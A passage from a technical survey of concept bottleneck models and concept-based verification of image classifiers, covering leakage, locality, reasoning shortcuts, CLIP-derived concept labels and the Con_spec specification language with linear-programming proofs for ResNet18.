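*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective, which penalises a neuron for failing to predict its concept but not for also encoding other information. In the worst case, a single neuron could encode the whole image and still satisfy the objective.

The remedy adds random noise to each neuron and pulls its value towards 3 if the concept is present and towards −3 if it is absent. A neuron that stays close to one of these two values can carry little information beyond whether the concept is present. A weight γ sets the strength of the pull.

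To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some image properties from the concept list. In Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated scenes, the model had to name an object's shape, and the withheld properties included the colours of the floor and wall. They then trained small classifiers to guess the withheld properties from the true concepts alone, then from the true concepts and the neurons together. The leakage score is the share of the uncertainty about a withheld property that the neurons remove.

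| Images | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, large γ | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, large γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (scenes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The Shapes3D accuracies are the clearest evidence of leakage. A variant whose head receives only rounded concepts reached 29.7% accuracy, so the named concepts contain little information about an object's shape. The ordinary model reached 100%, so its head must have received the missing shape information through the concept neurons.

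The penalty removed the measured leakage on the artificial images, but much less of it on photographs. On birds, the reduction was about as large as the variation between runs. Concept accuracy fell only slightly, from 96.3% to 95.8% on birds.

A low score doesn't prove that leakage is gone, either. With the smallest γ, the score on Shapes3D fell to 2.5% but task accuracy stayed at 100.0%. The score tracks floor and wall colours, so it wouldn't detect neurons that encode the object's shape directly.

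*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) proposes a similar penalty and reports less leakage and higher concept and class accuracy than existing methods. Both results can be right, since a penalty may also prevent overfitting. But no penalty can supply information that the concepts lack, so removing leakage must reduce accuracy on tasks that need such information.

The penalty only acts on average over the training images, so a new image can still produce an intermediate value such as 0.5. Someone checking rules could limit the input scope to values near 3 and −3, where rules that fail on intermediate values might hold, but the car would then need a runtime monitor to detect values outside that scope.

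Rounding each value, the remedy from the previous section, gives a firmer guarantee because the head then receives only one bit per concept. A rounded neuron can still carry extra information, but only if its value is wrong for some images, which lowers its measured accuracy. How much accuracy the model loses from rounding depends on the concept list. The loss was about 70 percentage points on Shapes3D but only two on birds.

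### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that most real concept lists are incomplete, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. He trained bird classifiers with only 22 concepts. A model without leakage identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A *hybrid* model, which adds 500 unlabelled neurons to the concepts, reached 73.3% with nearly the same concept scores.

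He calls leakage *benign* if the extra neurons supply the information about the answer that the concepts leave out, and the information about each concept stays in that concept's own neuron. To encourage this, he adds a training loss that penalizes the errors the model makes after a person has corrected every concept. With that loss, an average of 4.3 of the hybrid's five largest weights for a species matched those of the model without leakage, compared with only two when the loss was left out.

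Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that these conditions don't make corrections safe. They construct a case where the second condition holds exactly and the first holds as closely as desired, yet correcting a concept can increase the error by any amount.

For example, suppose a head computes 2 · red + *z*, where *z* comes from an unlabelled neuron, and the correct total for red signs is 2. The "red" neuron outputs 0 for faded red signs, but training has made *z* equal 2 on exactly those signs, so the total is still correct. If a person then corrects red from 0 to 1, the total becomes 4.

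Verghese and colleagues point out that users rarely correct every concept, so a loss that covers only full correction does not guard against partial corrections that make the answer worse. They add a loss that penalizes any single correction that does so, and report that the two losses together substantially reduce the harm.

Neither training loss helps much with proofs. In a hybrid model, a rule such as "if red and octagonal, then stop sign" has to hold for every value of the 500 extra neurons. Unless engineers limit and monitor these hundreds of unnamed values, a linear head can satisfy the rule only if the extra neurons have no effect on whether it chooses "stop sign", as with unbounded logits.

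### Predicting the colour of a hidden tail

Leakage is information that a neuron carries besides its concept. A separate issue is whether the neuron's output depends on the part of the image where the concept is. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) calls this property *locality* and tests it by changing pixels elsewhere in the image.

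Let *L* be the region of image *x* that determines concept *j*, such as the pixels of a bird's tail for "tail colour". Their strictest measure is

the maximum of |*g*(*x*′)ⱼ − *g*(*x*)ⱼ| over all images *x*′ that match *x* inside *L*,

averaged over the concepts. A model that respects locality scores 0. A score of 1 means that changes outside the region can turn a confident "yes" into a confident "no".

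Raman and colleagues first used simple images with a triangle or square at each of several positions. The shapes were independent, so one shape gave no clue about the others. All the models reached perfect concept accuracy, yet every score was at least 0.4, and models with seven layers scored above 0.9. Depth affected the scores more than the number of parameters did. Training on attacked images didn't solve the problem.

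That search allows bizarre pixel values, so it shows how someone could fool a neuron more than what the neuron normally uses. A milder test covers part of the image with black. On the simple shapes, covering the relevant region changed a seven-layer model's prediction by 0.50 on average, compared with 0.05 for an unrelated region. By this test, the model mostly used the correct shape.

On bird photographs, covering the relevant body part changed predictions by 0.113, only slightly more than the 0.107 change from covering an unrelated part. In one example, the model still predicted the tail's colour with the tail hidden, apparently from the head and body. The masks were discs around one marked point per body part, so some relevant pixels may have stayed visible, which would also shrink the difference. The gap was wider for everyday objects such as bowls and spoons, at 0.144 against 0.095.

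Raman and colleagues explain this with a bound on how well a model can guess a concept from others. Suppose that *s* other concepts each have a value that occurs in at least a share β of images and predicts the missing concept with an error of at most α. Guessing from them alone then gives an error of at most

α + (1 − β)ˢ.

With ten such concepts, β = 0.3 and α = 0.02, the bound is 4.8%. A tail-colour neuron that used no pixel of the tail could therefore come close to the average concept error of 3.4% that Koh and colleagues measured on birds. (The second term seems to require that the other concepts vary independently, since ten copies of one concept are no more informative than one.)

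This is a more serious problem for a checked rule than leakage, because it affects whether the neuron's output is above or below 0.5. If the octagon neuron responds to red paint, a proof of "stop sign implies octagonal" doesn't rule out the network classifying red signs of other shapes as stop signs.

More varied training images make concept predictions more consistent. Raman and colleagues compared images with the same true value of a concept and measured how far the predictions differed. Training on half of the possible concept combinations instead of a quarter reduced the difference to 0.06 on simple shapes and 0.14 on birds and everyday objects. Dankworth and colleagues apply the same idea with artificial road signs.

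Unlike "octagonal", locality can be written as a formula once someone has marked the region *L*. A verifier could in principle prove that, for a given image, no change outside *L* moves a neuron's output across 0.5. Raman and colleagues only search for such changes, so their scores are lower limits on the true maximum. A proof would have to cover all of *g* and much larger changes than the usual small ε.

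### Every label right, every concept wrong

Some researchers train models without concept labels, hoping that a known rule and the correct final answers will determine the concepts. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies when this fails. A *reasoning shortcut* is a set of wrong concepts that still yields the right answer on all training examples.

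Suppose a car must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. If *g* reports every pedestrian as a red light and every red light as a pedestrian, the car still stops. A solver can prove that the head obeys "if pedestrian or red light, then stop", and no training example contradicts the model. The mistake shows only when the two concepts require different actions, as when an ambulance may pass a red light but must still stop for a pedestrian.

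Their experiments use two handwritten digits. When the task is to add them, the answers determine the digits, and a bottleneck model trained without concept labels achieved F1 scores of 0.98 for answers and 0.99 for concepts. When the task is only to predict whether the sum is odd, a model can replace every even digit with 0 and every odd digit with 1 and still answer correctly. On this task, a model with the correct rule built in scored 0.99 for answers but 0.43 for concepts. The bottleneck model, which also had to learn the rule, scored 0.90 for answers and 0.09 for concepts.

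Many more shortcuts are possible when the model learns the rule as well as the concepts. For a restricted set of small digits, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 shortcuts with a fixed rule and about 100,000 with a learned one.

*Identifiability* means that the training data leave only the intended solution, apart from harmless changes such as reordering the concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues assume that the image determines the true concepts, that the concepts determine the answer, and that the head gets no advantage from spreading probability over several concept values. They prove that if there are no shortcuts among models that assign one definite output to every input, then any model that fits the data perfectly has the intended concepts and rule. The theorem applies to adding digits but not to predicting whether a sum is odd or even.

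Labels for every concept provably exclude wrong concepts in this setting, but they don't guarantee that the model learns the right head. In one test, the training set included pairs with an odd digit before an even one, but none with an even digit before an odd one. A model trained with full concept labels scored 0.97 on the kinds of pairs it had seen and 0.40 on the missing kind. Also training the head directly on the true concepts raised the score on the missing kind to 0.97.

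Here a formal check can find errors that concept labels can't. A program could run the head on all 100 pairs of digits and find the wrong answers for even-odd pairs without any new images, but it couldn't detect that *g* had merged all the even digits. Concept labels and a formal check of the head therefore check different parts of the model. Bortolotti and colleagues list the kind of formal verification that Xie and colleagues propose among the uses that depend on good concepts.

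### Labels from a vision-language model

Concept labels are expensive, so many recent bottleneck models get them from a vision-language model such as CLIP. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compares such labels with the reference labels of three datasets. It also tests Grounding DINO, which locates things described in words, and LLaVA, which answers questions about an image. The table gives precision (the share of reported concepts that are correct) and recall (the share of present concepts that the model reports).

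| Source of labels | Artificial scenes | Celebrity faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

Only Grounding DINO on birds came close to the reference. Debole and colleagues suspect that the models did badly on the artificial scenes because the simple colours and shapes look unlike their training images. They didn't test larger models, which might label better.

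They then trained bottleneck models on labels from each source, using the same list of concepts. On faces, models trained on machine-made labels scored 0.95 to 0.99 at predicting the person's recorded gender, and a model trained on human labels scored 0.95. But the machine-label models' concept scores were only 0.32 to 0.51, compared with 0.75 for the human-label model. The concept score is supposed to be the area under the ROC curve, for which guessing gives 0.5. Values as low as 0.32 suggest it was calculated differently, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the numbers.

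The leakage test starts with the concepts least related to the answer and adds the others one by one. At each step, it compares how well a simple classifier predicts the answer from the neurons and from the true concept labels. On faces, leakage was 0.41 with human labels and between 0.42 and 0.99 with machine-made ones, where 1 is the maximum. On birds, leakage was higher with human labels (0.10) than with machine-made ones (at most 0.02). Low leakage can also mean that a neuron carries little information of any kind. Two of the low-leakage bird models had concept scores of only 0.25.

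Labeling errors change what a rule means. If some round signs are labeled octagonal in the training data, *g* learns to classify them as octagonal, and a proof about "octagonal" then covers those signs too. Concept accuracy can still be high despite these errors if the test labels came from the same source.

Human labels have flaws too. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) reviews 123 papers on concept bottlenecks. The bird photographs, used in 72 of them, have noisy and missing labels and some subjective concepts. The paper's alternative is to generate images whose true concepts are known by construction. One task is to check a completed Sudoku board using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. The board is valid only if all 27 hold.

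The Sudoku task also shows how small concept errors add up. If each concept were wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, a system with a perfect head would reject 1 − 0.99²⁷, or about 24%, of valid boards. Using a solver to prove that the head implements the rules of Sudoku exactly would not reduce this figure.

### Showing where a concept comes from

A concept neuron may respond to the wrong region of an image. One way to address this is to show which region it responds to, as Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) do for medical images in *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*. They use "verifiable" to mean that a person can inspect the visual evidence for a concept, and they don't prove anything about the network.

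Their model reads its concepts from the internal code of an image generator. An encoder turns a photograph of a skin lesion into this code, and the generator can rebuild the picture from it. To examine a concept, the program moves the code in the direction that raises or lowers the concept's score, generates the altered pictures and marks the pixels that changed most. It repeats this with weaker and stronger changes and keeps the pixels that were marked in several of the runs.

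A doctor can then see whether "irregular streaks" altered the lesion or the skin around it. This can expose a neuron that relies on the wrong region, but only in the images someone inspects. Fang and colleagues support their claim of more precise maps with example pictures but no numerical score. The program also marks at most about 5% of the pixels in each map before combining the maps, so the small, sharp regions are partly a result of the method.

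Their final step needs almost no solving, because anyone can see which rules hold. The model reports melanoma if it finds at least two of seven concepts, and an abnormal chest X-ray if it finds at least one of fourteen. Nearly all the uncertainty is in detecting the concepts, where the average F1 score was 63% on skin lesions and 39% on X-rays.

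## Con_spec: specifications in words, read from CLIP embeddings

Most of the detectors and bottleneck layers described so far need labelled images for every concept. The Con_spec language instead takes a concept's meaning from CLIP's text encoder, so an engineer can add "wheels" to a specification by typing the word. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues presented the language in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* and tried it on the image classifier ResNet18.

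### Comparing the strength of two concepts

Con_spec has two basic statements. The *strength predicate* >(*x*, *a*, *b*), usually shortened to *a* > *b*, means that concept *a* is stronger than concept *b* in image *x*. The statement predict(*x*, *c*) means that the network assigns *x* to class *c*. Specifications join these statements with "and", "or" and "not", which can also express "if … then".

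The strengths come from a *concept map*, *rep*, which assigns each concept name a function that turns an image into a number. "Wheels > ears" is true if rep(wheels)(*x*) is larger than rep(ears)(*x*), and predict(*x*, truck) is true if "truck" alone has the highest score. A network satisfies a specification if the whole expression is true for every *x* in the input scope *B*.

Mangal and colleagues allow any functions in *rep*, including neural networks, so the stop-sign detector from NESAL would qualify if it produced a score. Changing the functions can change whether the network satisfies a specification, even if the specification's wording stays the same. Con_spec is narrower than NESAL in that each expression describes only one network and one image, so it can't compare the network's answers for two loan applicants.

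Because the language only compares strengths, it cannot directly express that an image contains wheels. The closest substitute is hasCon(*x*, *a*), which is true if concept *a* is stronger than every other concept on a list. Suppose the strengths in a photograph of a truck are 0.27 for wheels, 0.24 for metallic and 0.19 for ears. If the list contained all three concepts, hasCon would be true for wheels but false for metallic, and no image could have two of them at once. Mangal and colleagues therefore usually list only concepts that are irrelevant to the image. If the list contains only ears, hasCon is true for both wheels and metallic.

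"Has wheels" then means "resembles wheels more than ears". That may also be true of a photograph of an empty beach, since one of the two strengths will almost always be higher. The list is also hard to choose in advance, because the irrelevant concepts depend on what the image shows.

### Concepts in the condition and in the conclusion

For a classifier with the classes cat, dog, bird, car and truck, Mangal and colleagues give this example:

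hasCon(metallic) ∧ hasCon(wheels) ∧ ¬hasCon(ears) → predict(truck) ∨ predict(car)

The symbol ¬ means "not". Like the stop-sign rule, this specification describes a kind of image and requires the right answer for it. An engineer would use it to look for vehicles that the network classifies as animals.

The choice of lists also affects this rule. If all three uses of hasCon shared a list containing only "ears", hasCon(ears) would be true of every image, because there would be no other concept to compare with ears. The condition could then never hold, so any proof of the rule would be vacuous. If the list for "ears" contains "metallic" instead, the third part of the condition is redundant, because an image in which metallic is stronger than ears already satisfies it.

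The second example has the concepts in the conclusion:

predict(truck) → wheels > ears

The rule that wheels must be stronger than ears whenever the network answers "truck" is meant to check whether the network gives that answer for what Mangal and colleagues call the "right" reasons. They describe such rules as formal explanations of the network's decisions. But a network could satisfy this rule while basing its answer on the road under the vehicle. The rule also doesn't cover trucks that the network misses, so a network that never outputs "truck" satisfies it.

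It makes more sense as the logically equivalent prohibition "if ears are at least as strong as wheels, don't predict truck". This would catch a network that classified a horse as a truck, provided that the strengths were right for the horse.

### From a word to a direction

To turn a word into a vector, Mangal and colleagues insert it into 69 caption templates, such as "a blurry photo of a {}" and "a photo containing a {} object". CLIP's text encoder turns each caption into an embedding, and the mean of these embeddings is the concept's direction. Averaging reduces the influence of any one phrasing. The strength of the concept in an image is the cosine similarity between this direction and the image's CLIP embedding.

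Most of the templates suit nouns better than adjectives. Only six contain the word "object", so the direction for "metallic" depends mostly on odd phrases such as "a photo of many metallic". The wording of the captions is therefore part of the specification.

In a two-dimensional toy example, the direction for wheels is (0.6, 0.8) and the direction for ears is (0.8, −0.6), both of length 1. An image with the embedding (2, 1) has dot products 2 · 0.6 + 1 · 0.8 = 2 with wheels and 2 · 0.8 − 1 · 0.6 = 1 with ears. Dividing both by the embedding's length, about 2.24, gives the cosines 0.89 and 0.45, so "wheels > ears" is true. The embedding's length cancels from the comparison, as it does with CLIP's class captions, leaving a single linear inequality whose boundary is determined by two words.

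### Translating ResNet18's embeddings into CLIP's

So far, the strengths depend on CLIP's image encoder, which means a proof about ResNet18 would have to cover two large image networks at once, as in NESAL. CLIP's text directions also can't be compared directly with ResNet18's embeddings. Both networks' embeddings have 512 numbers in this experiment, but the networks learned them separately, so the same position in each has no common meaning.

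Mangal and colleagues connect the two spaces with a method from Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*. Let *e*(*x*) be ResNet18's embedding of an image and *v*(*x*) CLIP's. The method looks for an *affine map*, which multiplies an embedding by a matrix *M* and adds a vector *d*. Training chooses *M* and *d* to minimise the average over the training images of

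‖*M* *e*(*x*) + *d* − *v*(*x*)‖²,

the squared distance between the mapped embedding and CLIP's own. This is ordinary linear regression, with 512 numbers to predict, and it needs images but no labels. The strength of a concept with direction *t* is now

rep(concept)(*x*) = cos(*M* *e*(*x*) + *d*, *t*).

Both this strength and the network's answer depend on the image only through *e*(*x*), so a solver can leave out both image encoders.

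Moayeri and colleagues restrict the map to this simple form because a more flexible one might change the meaning of the embeddings. A deep network placed between the two spaces could separate concepts that ResNet18 does not, and the result would describe the map more than it described ResNet18.

An affine map can still produce scores for a concept that the network's embedding doesn't encode, because regression uses any correlation in the data. Suppose the embedding is a single number, 1 for trucks and 0 for cars, whether or not they have lettering. CLIP's strength for "text" is 0.8 on vehicles with lettering and 0.2 on the others. If three quarters of the trucks and none of the cars have lettering, the best-fitting map assigns 0.65 to every truck and 0.2 to every car. A plain white truck then scores 0.65 for "text", although it has no lettering and the embedding would be the same if it did.

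The approach works surprisingly well across networks. Moayeri and colleagues mapped the embeddings of many image networks trained only on ImageNet into CLIP's space, then classified each image by the nearest caption embedding. On a task with 17 broad categories, some networks trained without labels reached 85% accuracy. Most networks beat CLIP at naming the colour of a plain patch, but they were barely better than chance at recognising digits.

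### When two embedding spaces match

Mangal and colleagues call two embedding spaces *faithfully aligned* if some map *r* satisfies

*r*(*e*(*x*)) = *v*(*x*) for every image *x*.

In that case it makes no difference whether the strengths come from CLIP's own image encoder or from ResNet18's mapped embeddings. The condition is strict, since no map can satisfy it if two images have the same ResNet18 embedding but different CLIP embeddings. The map would have to give two results for one input.

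For the learned map, Mangal and colleagues report an *R*² of 0.786 on the test images. *R*² is the share of the variation in CLIP's embeddings that the map predicts. A perfect map would score 1, and one that always predicted the average embedding would score 0. Mangal and colleagues also cite a low mean squared error of 0.963, but this is probably the same evidence in different units. Moayeri and colleagues rescale embeddings to a variance of 4.5 before fitting, and 0.963 is 21.4% of 4.5, which equals the share of the variation that the map fails to predict (1 − 0.786).

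An overall figure also doesn't show which concepts the map preserves. The difference between "wheels" and "ears" may account for much of the variation that the map predicts, while the difference between "text" and "tail" may lie mostly in the fifth that it doesn't.

### Testing the concepts on RIVAL10

The test images come from RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes. People labelled each photograph for a range of attributes, and Mangal and colleagues use 18 of these as concepts. They call a concept relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training photographs have it, and expect every relevant concept to be stronger than every irrelevant one. A class with *n* relevant concepts therefore has *n* · (18 − *n*) strength predicates. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up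 by many of the same researchers, lists the relevant concepts.

| Class | Relevant concepts | Strength predicates |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | wheels, text, metallic, rectangular, long, tall | 72 |
| Car | wheels, metallic, rectangular | 45 |
| Plane | wings, metallic, long, tall | 56 |
| Ship | metallic, rectangular, wet, long, tall | 65 |
| Cat | ears, coloured eyes, hairy | 45 |
| Dog | long snout, floppy ears, ears, hairy | 56 |
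| Equine | long snout, ears, tail, mane, hairy | 65 |
| Deer | long snout, horns, ears, hairy | 56 |
| Frog | wet | 17 |
| Bird | wings, beak, patterned | 45 |
| Total | | 522 |

Mangal and colleagues measured each predicate's *satisfaction probability*, the share of the class's test images for which the predicate is true. They show the results for trucks and cars as colour-coded grids, without averages, and describe the rates as "consistently high" except for predicates involving "text". They saw similar patterns with CLIP's own image embeddings and with ResNet18's mapped embeddings.

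The results are less favourable under a stricter count. When they later tried to prove specifications for CLIP itself, they kept only predicates that were true of more than 95% of the training images. This left 37 of 72 candidate specifications for trucks and 32 of 45 for cars. "Text" accounts for only 12 of the truck predicates, so at least 23 others also seem to have failed the 95% threshold.

Some misses are not errors by CLIP. The 70% rule that Mangal and colleagues use makes it unlikely that even an ideal concept map would satisfy sensible predicates every time, although they argue that it would. Under this rule, a concept can count as relevant to trucks even if almost 30% of trucks lack it, and as irrelevant even if up to 70% have it. The list also treats "tail" as irrelevant for planes, although a plane has a tail in ordinary English.

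High rates are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the test groups images by class. A concept map that gave "wheels" a high strength for anything recognisable as a truck would pass even if it ignored the wheels. Moayeri and colleagues avoided part of this problem for ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet18, by checking the strengths against the labels of individual photographs. In a random pair of photographs, one with an attribute and one without, the strength was higher for the one with the attribute about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Results were best for parts of objects and worst for colours. This test still mixes classes, so recognising trucks would also help with "wheels".

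### Why "text" does badly

"Text" is also weak with CLIP's own image embeddings, so the map isn't the only cause. Moayeri and colleagues report that CLIP also had trouble recognising handwritten digits. But reading a character is harder than noticing that a truck has writing on it, so this only partly explains the weakness. The captions may contribute, since "a photo of text" fits a printed page better than a truck with a company name on its side.

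Another possible cause is the way CLIP arranges its embeddings. Images and texts occupy separate regions of the space, so the average image may be closer to some words than to others. If it is closer to "tail" than to "text", comparisons between the two are biased against "text" whatever the picture shows. To reduce such effects, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, subtract the average embedding from images and concepts before comparing them. Con_spec's definition of strength has no such correction, and nobody seems to have tested whether one would improve the results for "text".

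For ResNet18's mapped embeddings, Hu and colleagues name "metallic > tail" as one further exception among correctly classified trucks. This may be because internet captions also use "tail" for parts of vehicles, as in "tail light". CLIP's text encoder receives only the word, without the photograph that the people who labelled RIVAL10 could use to decide what it meant.

### The plane that ResNet18 calls a ship

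CLIP correctly classified a RIVAL10 photograph of a plane, but ResNet18 classified it as a ship. When Mangal and colleagues mapped ResNet18's embedding of the photograph into CLIP's space, the nearest class caption was also "ship". In a second case, CLIP correctly classified a ship, but ResNet18's prediction and the caption nearest its mapped embedding were both "frog".

Mangal and colleagues conclude that the two spaces are not faithfully aligned. The examples show only that this particular map fails on these images, and a different map might succeed. This is still a problem in practice, because a proof would use the learned map.

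The relevance table implies the rule "if ship, then wet > wings". If the concept strengths came from CLIP's own image encoder, "wings" would probably be stronger than "wet" for the plane, so the photograph would violate the rule and expose the network's mistake. If they came from the mapped embedding, which resembles that of a ship, "wet" would probably be stronger, and the photograph would satisfy the rule even though the network is wrong. Mangal and colleagues don't give the concept strengths for this image, but the class captions suggest these results.

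With the map, a strength predicate therefore describes ResNet18's internal representation, or at least what a linear map can predict from it, which may differ from what the image shows. That is the right thing to measure when checking whether the network's answer fits its own representation, but it is a serious weakness when checking whether the answer is correct, because the encoder's mistakes affect both sides of the rule. The right-hand-bend detector for Audi's network had the same weakness.

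### How often the concepts fail together with the network

Hu and colleagues looked at the 163 test images that ResNet18 misclassified, 145 of which CLIP classified correctly. For 61 of those 145, the mapped embedding led to a wrong class, as with the plane, so they attribute the mistake to the encoder. For the other 84, the mapped embedding still gave the right class, so they attribute the mistake to the head.

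The concept predicates differed between the two groups as expected. For the 14 misclassified trucks with head errors, only two of the 72 truck predicates had satisfaction rates more than 0.2 away from those of correctly classified trucks. For the eight with encoder errors, ten predicates differed by 0.25 to 0.45, and most of these involved wheels or text. Both groups are very small, and two images are enough to change a rate by 0.25 in the group of eight.

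The division into encoder and head errors is uncertain. To test it, Hu and colleagues damaged ResNet18 by randomising some of its weights. When they spread the damage across the encoder, the method attributed 4,271 errors to the encoder and 405 to the head. When they damaged the head, it attributed 101 to the encoder and 4,571 to the head. But when they damaged only one late block of the encoder, it wrongly attributed most of the errors to the head (3,064, compared with 1,183 to the encoder).

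The term "head error" also overstates the finding. Choosing the nearest class caption after an affine map applies a second linear classifier to ResNet18's embedding. The 84 head errors are images on which one linear classifier is right and the other is wrong, and any two classifiers will sometimes disagree. Hu and colleagues do not report how many images ResNet18 gets right and the mapped embedding gets wrong. Those images matter for a specification because they can make a correct answer look like a violation.

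Deliberate attacks make the shared mistakes much more common. Hu and colleagues changed every test image by at most 8/255 per pixel value, and ResNet18's accuracy fell to zero. Their method attributed 93% of these mistakes to the encoder. Among the altered images that ResNet18 classified as trucks, most of the truck predicates were true, although none of the images showed a truck. A rule such as "if truck, then wheels > ears" would therefore miss many of these mistakes.

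### Testing whether the head uses a concept

The rule about trucks and wheels also doesn't show whether the head uses wheels at all. Canizales and colleagues test this by removing concepts from the embedding. They map a network's embedding into CLIP's space, set the strength of a chosen concept to zero, map the result back with a second affine map and run the head on it. One of their methods also keeps the strengths of the other listed concepts unchanged. If the head's answer changes, it depended on the removed concept.

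They search for the smallest sets of concepts that preserve an answer when all the other listed concepts are removed, and for the smallest sets whose removal changes it. For some correctly classified ships, keeping "harbour" alone preserved the answer. A network that recognises ships by their surroundings could still satisfy "if ship, then wet > wings", so the removal test can reveal a dubious reason that the Con_spec rule would miss.

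The test depends on the accuracy of the maps in both directions. Canizales and colleagues leave out images whose classification changes on the round trip even when every concept is kept. To limit the combinations they test, they also assume that restoring a concept never turns the original answer into a different one. They support this assumption with experiments but don't prove it. An embedding without "wheels" may also be one that no photograph produces, in which case the head's answer for it is weak evidence of how the network classifies real trucks.

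## Proving Con_spec specifications for an image classifier

With the affine map, a solver can check a Con_spec rule without processing any images. The main theorem in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* reduces a claim about a whole network to a claim about its head, which for ResNet18 is a single linear layer. Mangal and colleagues used the theorem to try to prove rules such as "if truck, then wheels > ears" for ResNet18 and for CLIP itself.

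### Why the encoder drops out

Write the network as *f*(*x*) = *h*(*e*(*x*)) again, with encoder *e* and head *h*. Since the concept map *rep* uses only an image's embedding, it has a version *rep*′ that takes an embedding *w* directly:

rep′(concept)(*w*) = cos(*M* *w* + *d*, *t*),

where *t* is the concept's direction in CLIP's space. If *B* is a set of images and *e*(*B*) is the set of their embeddings, the theorem reads

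*f* satisfies *E* on *B* under *rep* ⇔ *h* satisfies *E* on *e*(*B*) under *rep*′

for every Con_spec specification *E*.

The proof is by induction on the structure of the specification. Take any image *x* with embedding *w*. The network's answer for *x* is the head's answer for *w*, so predict(truck) has the same truth value for both. Each concept has the same strength for *x* and *w*, so comparisons such as "wheels > ears" also have the same truth value. Every other specification combines such statements with "and", "or" and "not", so its truth value is the same too. The set *e*(*B*) consists of the embeddings of the images in *B*, so a counterexample in either set gives a counterexample in the other.

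In practice, nobody can write down *e*(*B*) for an interesting set of images. Mangal and colleagues instead choose a set *S* of embeddings and let *B* be all the images whose embeddings lie in *S*, so a proof over *S* covers all of them. As with Audi's network, a counterexample may be a vector that no image produces, and anyone relying on the proof has to check that each new image's embedding lies in *S*.

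### Turning a rule into linear constraints

To check "if truck, then wheels > ears", the solver searches for an embedding *w* that satisfies four conditions:

*lᵢ* ≤ *wᵢ* ≤ *uᵢ* for every feature *i*

*A*_truck · *w* + *b*_truck ≥ *A*_k · *w* + *b*_k for every other class *k*

*z* = *M* *w* + *d*

cos(*z*, *t*_ears) ≥ cos(*z*, *t*_wheels)

The first condition keeps *w* inside a box *S*, which has a lower and an upper limit for each of the 512 numbers in the embedding. The second requires the head to output "truck", where *A* and *b* are the head's weights and constants. The third maps *w* into CLIP's space, and the fourth is the negation of "wheels > ears".

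Only the fourth condition looks nonlinear, because a cosine involves division by the length of *z*. But that length cancels, as before, which leaves

*z* · (*t*_ears / ‖*t*_ears‖ − *t*_wheels / ‖*t*_wheels‖) ≥ 0.

The bracket contains only fixed numbers from CLIP's text encoder, so the inequality is linear in *z*. Since *z* is a linear expression in *w* plus a constant, linear programming can decide the whole problem.

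A fixed threshold would not work this way. Suppose a specification counted wheels as present when their cosine similarity exceeded 0.25. The condition would become

*z* · *t*_wheels / ‖*t*_wheels‖ > 0.25 · ‖*z*‖,

and the length ‖*z*‖, the square root of a sum of squares, would remain. Con_spec's restriction to comparisons makes it awkward to state that an image contains wheels, but it keeps the problem linear.

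Some rules need several linear programs. If a rule requires a five-class network to output "truck" or "car", a counterexample can output any of the other three classes, and each class needs its own linear program. Integer programming solvers handle such cases with binary variables. A head with ReLU layers would bring back the cases that slow down other verifiers.

Mangal and colleagues also measure how badly a rule can fail. They replace the 0 in the last inequality with a variable ε and use the solver to find the largest possible ε. A positive value is the size of the worst violation, and a negative value means the rule holds with some margin. Because the length of *z* has been cancelled, ε is the difference between the two cosines multiplied by that length. Long embeddings can therefore produce large violations even when the cosines differ only slightly.

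### An example with two features

Suppose an embedding has two features, *w*₁ and *w*₂, and the head chooses "truck" when *w*₁ ≥ *w*₂. The direction for wheels is (1, 0), the direction for ears is (0.6, 0.8), and the affine map leaves the embedding unchanged. Both directions have length 1, so the violation of "wheels > ears" is

(0.6*w*₁ + 0.8*w*₂) − *w*₁ = 0.8*w*₂ − 0.4*w*₁.

If both features can take any value from 0 to 1, the largest violation on the "truck" side is 0.4, at the point (1, 1). The head only just predicts "truck" there. Before division by the embedding's length, the strength of wheels is 1 and the strength of ears is 1.4.

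Now let *w*₁ lie between 0.8 and 1 and *w*₂ between 0 and 0.3. The worst point is (0.8, 0.3), where the expression equals 0.24 − 0.32 = −0.08, so the rule holds throughout this smaller box with a margin of 0.08.

The head and the concepts are the same in both cases. Ears are stronger than wheels whenever *w*₂ is more than half of *w*₁, but the head outputs "truck" until *w*₂ exceeds *w*₁. Any box that includes points between the lines *w*₂ = *w*₁/2 and *w*₂ = *w*₁ contains a counterexample, so the result depends on the choice of box.

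### Three ways of drawing boxes for ResNet18

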